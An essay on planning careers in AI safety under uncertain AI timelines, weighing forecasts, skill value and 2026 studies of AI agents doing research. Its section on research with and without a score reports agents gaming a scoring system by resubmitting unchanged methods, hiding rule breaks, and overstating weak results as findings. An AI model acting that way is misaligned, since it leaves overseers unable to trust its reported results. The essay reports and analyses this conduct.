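Someone who expects AI to automate research within a few years has two separate worries. She may have too little time to use a skill that takes years to learn, and the skill may lose its value because AI can do the same work. A historian who starts a six-year doctorate on arms control may finish after governments have made the decisions she hoped to influence, even if AI can't do her work. A programmer may need only two months to learn to run standard experiments, but by the time he applies for a job, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) may run them for a few dollars an hour.

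### How much time there might be

In the 80,000 Hours interview of May 2026, Todd describes three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and much more general AI follows around 2030 or slightly earlier. In the middle scenario, obstacles such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing improvements and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

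Some forecasts favour the fast scenario. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028. Both companies can see their own systems at work, but they have a commercial interest in people believing that progress is fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. If that continued, AI that can now complete tasks of two days' work could, 13 to 15 months from now, complete tasks of a month's work.

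The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median forecast was an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a date of 2047. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

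These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because they concern different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of their field in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could do most machine learning research in 2029 and still be worse at diplomacy than a good diplomat in 2045. A would-be research engineer should therefore give more weight to the forecasts of fast progress than a would-be diplomat should, although automated research could also speed up the automation of other work.

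### A graduate and a senior official

Some people conclude that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's help would matter most, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could usually find something else useful to do later. Todd responds that a student might not even have graduated by 2029. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government job may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak, rather than exactly when advanced AI will arrive.

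The next table applies this to a graduate and a senior official, using invented numbers. Leverage is how much a given amount of ability achieves in a particular year. Here it falls by 20% a year, because more people join the field and because by a later year it may already be too late to help.

| Year | Leverage | Graduate's ability | Graduate's impact | Official's ability | Official's impact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
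| 2026 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2028 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 | 55 | 35 |
| 2030 | 0.41 | 4 | 1.6 | 60 | 25 |
| 2032 | 0.26 | 7 | 1.8 | 64 | 17 |
| 2034 | 0.17 | 9 | 1.5 | 67 | 11 |

The official should use his influence now, since he can't improve fast enough to make up for the lost time. The graduate's impact peaks in 2032, so she should care more about what a job will enable her to do then. But if leverage fell by 35% a year, her impact would also peak in 2026.

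Todd describes the best year as the one when rising ability crosses falling leverage. Strictly, it is the year when ability multiplied by leverage peaks, which happens when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. He sensibly concludes that most people should plan for a somewhat longer timeline than the shortest, and that younger people generally have more reason to do so.

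However, his comparison with the official is too favourable to waiting because it assumes that the graduate gets the influential job. If only one in 20 graduates does, the hundredfold advantage falls to fivefold on average, and lower still given the chance that the job comes too late.

### Plans that work in more than one scenario

| Plan started in late 2026 | Automated AI researcher in 2028 | In the early 2030s | After a long plateau |
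|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced manager moves into AI safety within months | More than a year of useful work | Several years of work, perhaps in a senior job | Keeps skills that other fields can use |
| Graduate spends one or two years at a growing company, studying AI safety in the evenings | Arrives late, or only just in time | Has both experience and field context | Can deepen either |
| Student begins a five-year doctorate in machine learning | Helps only if the research is useful before she finishes | Finishes around the deadline | Has time to use the whole training |
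| Graduate joins the civil service, hoping to lead a department | Is still junior | May have some influence | May reach the job |

The first plan does well in every column, but it isn't open to someone who has never managed anything. The second plan is fairly robust for a beginner, who could improve it by applying to AI safety organisations before she feels ready. Karnofsky thought it takes one to three years to get a first verdict on an aptitude, which still fits a short horizon. But he expected most of a person's impact to come only after decades, which is too long.

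80,000 Hours now gives timelines more weight than it did in 2024, and in *How not to lose your job to AI* it advises caution about starting a doctorate or a medical degree. It still thinks that one or two years of training can be worthwhile and that most students should finish university. It also thinks a doctorate can make sense if someone can do useful work during it, expects AI to progress slowly, or has no better option.

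Useful work along the way is probably the most important of these exceptions. Suppose two students start identical doctorates. One spends her first year on an evaluation that an AI company can use, while the other spends it on courses for a project due in 2031. If research is automated in 2028, the first student will already have contributed something. Path-first planners can protect themselves in the same way, by choosing targets they can reach in stages that are each useful.

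### Which skills gain value

Automation doesn't always reduce demand for the workers whose tasks it takes over. 80,000 Hours gives the example of American bank clerks. When cash machines spread, the number of clerks in each branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The total number of clerks rose for about two decades, and they spent more of their time talking to customers. Then online banking replaced much of their remaining work, and the number of clerks fell.

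From cases like this and from economic theory, 80,000 Hours derives four criteria for skills likely to gain value:

- **AI finds the work hard.** Economists would say that AI is a poor substitute for the worker.
- **People need the skill to put AI to use.** The skill complements AI, so better AI makes it more valuable.
- **People could use far more of what the skill produces.** Demand for the product is elastic, meaning that it grows a lot when the price falls.
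- **Other people find it slow to learn.** The supply of skilled workers is inelastic, so it can't quickly catch up with demand.

80,000 Hours recommends skills that are already valuable and meet at least two of these criteria. The criteria mainly concern what employers will pay for, so someone who aims to reduce risk would need to adjust them somewhat.

Which tasks AI does badly depends partly on how developers train it. They can reward a model for solving a maths problem because a computer can check the answer immediately. They can't easily reward it for setting an organisation's strategy, because the results take years and people disagree about whether they were good. How easily results can be checked is therefore a reasonable guide to which skills AI will learn later, but it doesn't show that AI will never learn them. In 2017, experts expected social skills and creativity to resist automation,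 but people now use AI for therapy and to generate ideas. In its article on AI and jobs, 80,000 Hours put AI's limit at software tasks of about an hour, but by May 2026 Todd was talking about several hours.

The need for people to direct AI is easier to observe. Todd says engineers who each run ten agents feel busier than before, because the agents write code faster than people can review it. An AI safety organisation may similarly find that it can run experiments faster than anyone can judge them. A bespoke tailor in Naples may be just as hard to replace as an engineer, but better AI doesn't give him more work. A shortage of reviewers is also a reason to automate reviewing, though, so someone who learns only to check code for known mistakes may not benefit for long.

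The demand criterion separates jobs that can look equally safe from automation. A nonprofit needs one set of annual accounts, however cheap accountancy becomes. By contrast, Todd reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. If each project took half as much work, METR would presumably do more of them. But nonprofits' budgets depend on donors, so demand can be limited even when plenty of useful work remains.

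80,000 Hours expects data-centre electricians to gain more than waiters because the electricians' skills take longer to learn. Customers may always prefer a human waiter, but many people can become one quickly. In a summary of the May interview, Qureshi lists the human touch instead of learning time, which would imply that waiters also gain. Todd's version is better, because a skill can be hard to automate without being scarce.

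For a beginner, this criterion conflicts with short timelines, because a skill that takes others eight years to learn will take her about eight years too. The criterion therefore favours people who already have such a skill, such as an official who has spent ten years learning how a ministry works. AI tutors may make some skills quicker to learn. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that spending a month or two learning to code has become more valuable, even if spending years on it has become less valuable.

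### Research with a score and research without one

Two studies from 2026 tested AI agents on different kinds of research. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents at Anthropic to do alignment research. They gave the agents ten known failures of AI models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and tried again.

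The score combined three to five tests, and a method got zero overall unless it improved every one. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero.

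The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the top score would have been roughly two and a half standard deviations of measurement noise above the average. The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, while a researcher cost $150.

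In another comparison, 30 groups of agents that began with a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. This suggests that an experienced person's first idea adds little on problems of this kind. It doesn't show that human research is useless to agents, since all the groups had read the same literature.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

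The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

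The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a small sample. But a second system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions and made nearly all the same mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so anyone planning around these weaknesses should check whether they still exist.

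The two results are bad news for a beginner whose main skill is trying many ways to improve results on somebody else's metric. That is much of the work of what MATS calls an Iterator, and agents can now do a good deal of it cheaply. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves. A beginner might therefore gain more lasting skill from building one evaluation and finding out how a model could cheat on it than from raising the score on an existing one.

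Some of the failures in the second study look like ordinary management problems. The agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and ignored limits on the paper's length. A competent project manager from any industry could have asked why they had stopped early, but would have been less able to tell them that their dataset was too small to answer the question or to suggest another direction. General management skills would have helped, but probably not enough to get the papers accepted.

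The ability to judge research matters most where no test can settle whether the research is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident that a system is safe. Even with fixed tests and monitoring in place, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule. A reviewer would have much less evidence to work with on a question that has no agreed test. The field therefore needs people who are better at finding such errors than most researchers are now, and experience alone may not teach them this skill.

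### Leading people and leading agents

If researchers become managers of AI agents, experience of managing people may help them. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether the same people are good at managing both in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. They recruited 249 people to lead teams in solving puzzles, such as working out why a machine had broken. Each leader had three followers, and all four team members knew some facts that the others didn't. The leader had to gather the followers' facts by text chat before time ran out, then say how likely each answer was.

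Each leader led six human teams and six teams of AI agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About half started with the human teams and half with the AI teams. Weidmann and colleagues repeatedly assigned the human followers at random, so good followers alone couldn't explain why a leader's teams kept doing well.

Leaders' scores with people and with agents had a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, and 0.67 before. Individual skills, such as typing and solving puzzles alone, explained some of this, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after controlling for them. Successful leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers. Cheerfulness predicted success in human teams, but less strongly in teams of agents.

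The experiment supports the idea that leading people and leading agents draw on much the same abilities. But like Deming's earlier evidence on social skills, it doesn't show that practice builds those abilities. People who scored higher on a general intelligence test also did better with both kinds of team. To find out whether practice helps, researchers would have to train some people to manage human teams and see whether they then got better results from agents than an untrained group did.

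The task was also far from AI safety research. The followers had the necessary facts, the puzzles had correct answers, and nobody had to notice that an agent's experiment was worthless. Weidmann and colleagues were trying to develop a cheaper test of leadership, and say they still need to compare its results with success in real jobs. An employer could use such a test alongside a research exercise, but shouldn't choose people simply because they are keen to manage agents, since people in the experiment who were more willing to lead agents tended to overestimate their own performance.

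### Where new people would learn judgement

An aptitude-first adviser can read this evidence as a reason to build judgement that transfers between roles. If agents can write the code and run the experiments, a person who sets priorities well and gets good work out of others can do more, and has less need for a narrow technique that may soon be obsolete. Todd expects many organisations to have fewer juniors and more managers overseeing agents.

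A path-first adviser can reply that people learn to judge experiments by running bad ones. A researcher who spends a week on an impressive result that turns out to be a bug is more suspicious of the next one. If agents do all the junior work, new researchers may never develop that suspicion. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this argument. It says AI is reducing the value of the entry-level jobs that used to prepare people for leadership, and recommends small organisations, side projects and managing a contractor as other ways to prepare.

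Some evidence suggests that junior jobs are disappearing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This affects both kinds of planner, since aptitude-first planners need a first job outside AI safety and path-first planners need one inside it. In AI safety, the shortage of supervisors that MATS found could worsen the problem, because senior researchers with a few spare hours a week may prefer to spend them on agents that produce results within the week rather than on junior researchers.

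Both readings could be right, because one is about how valuable judgement will be and the other is about how people acquire it. But they lead to different advice. If judgement is mostly portable, a beginner can learn to manage and let agents handle the technical work. If it comes from technical practice, she should do some experiments by hand even when an agent would be faster. Agents might also speed up her learning by giving her fifty results to judge in the time it once took to produce two, if she can find out which of her judgements were wrong.

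A fellowship could test this within a year. It could randomly assign 60 beginners either to run most of their experiments themselves for three months or to delegate most of them to AI agents, with equal supervision. Afterwards, both groups and 30 experienced managers from outside AI would review the same agent-written reports, some with serious flaws that experts had planted. They would look for the flaws, decide which projects to stop and suggest what to try next. Experts would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.

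If the managers did as well as the beginners, technical practice would matter less than path-first advisers suppose. If the beginners who had done their own experiments clearly beat those who had delegated, removing junior work would do real harm, and funders would have a reason to pay for some of it even when agents could do it more cheaply. Career records would provide more realistic evidence, but by the time today's beginners are supervising others, the forecasts of short timelines will have proved right or wrong.
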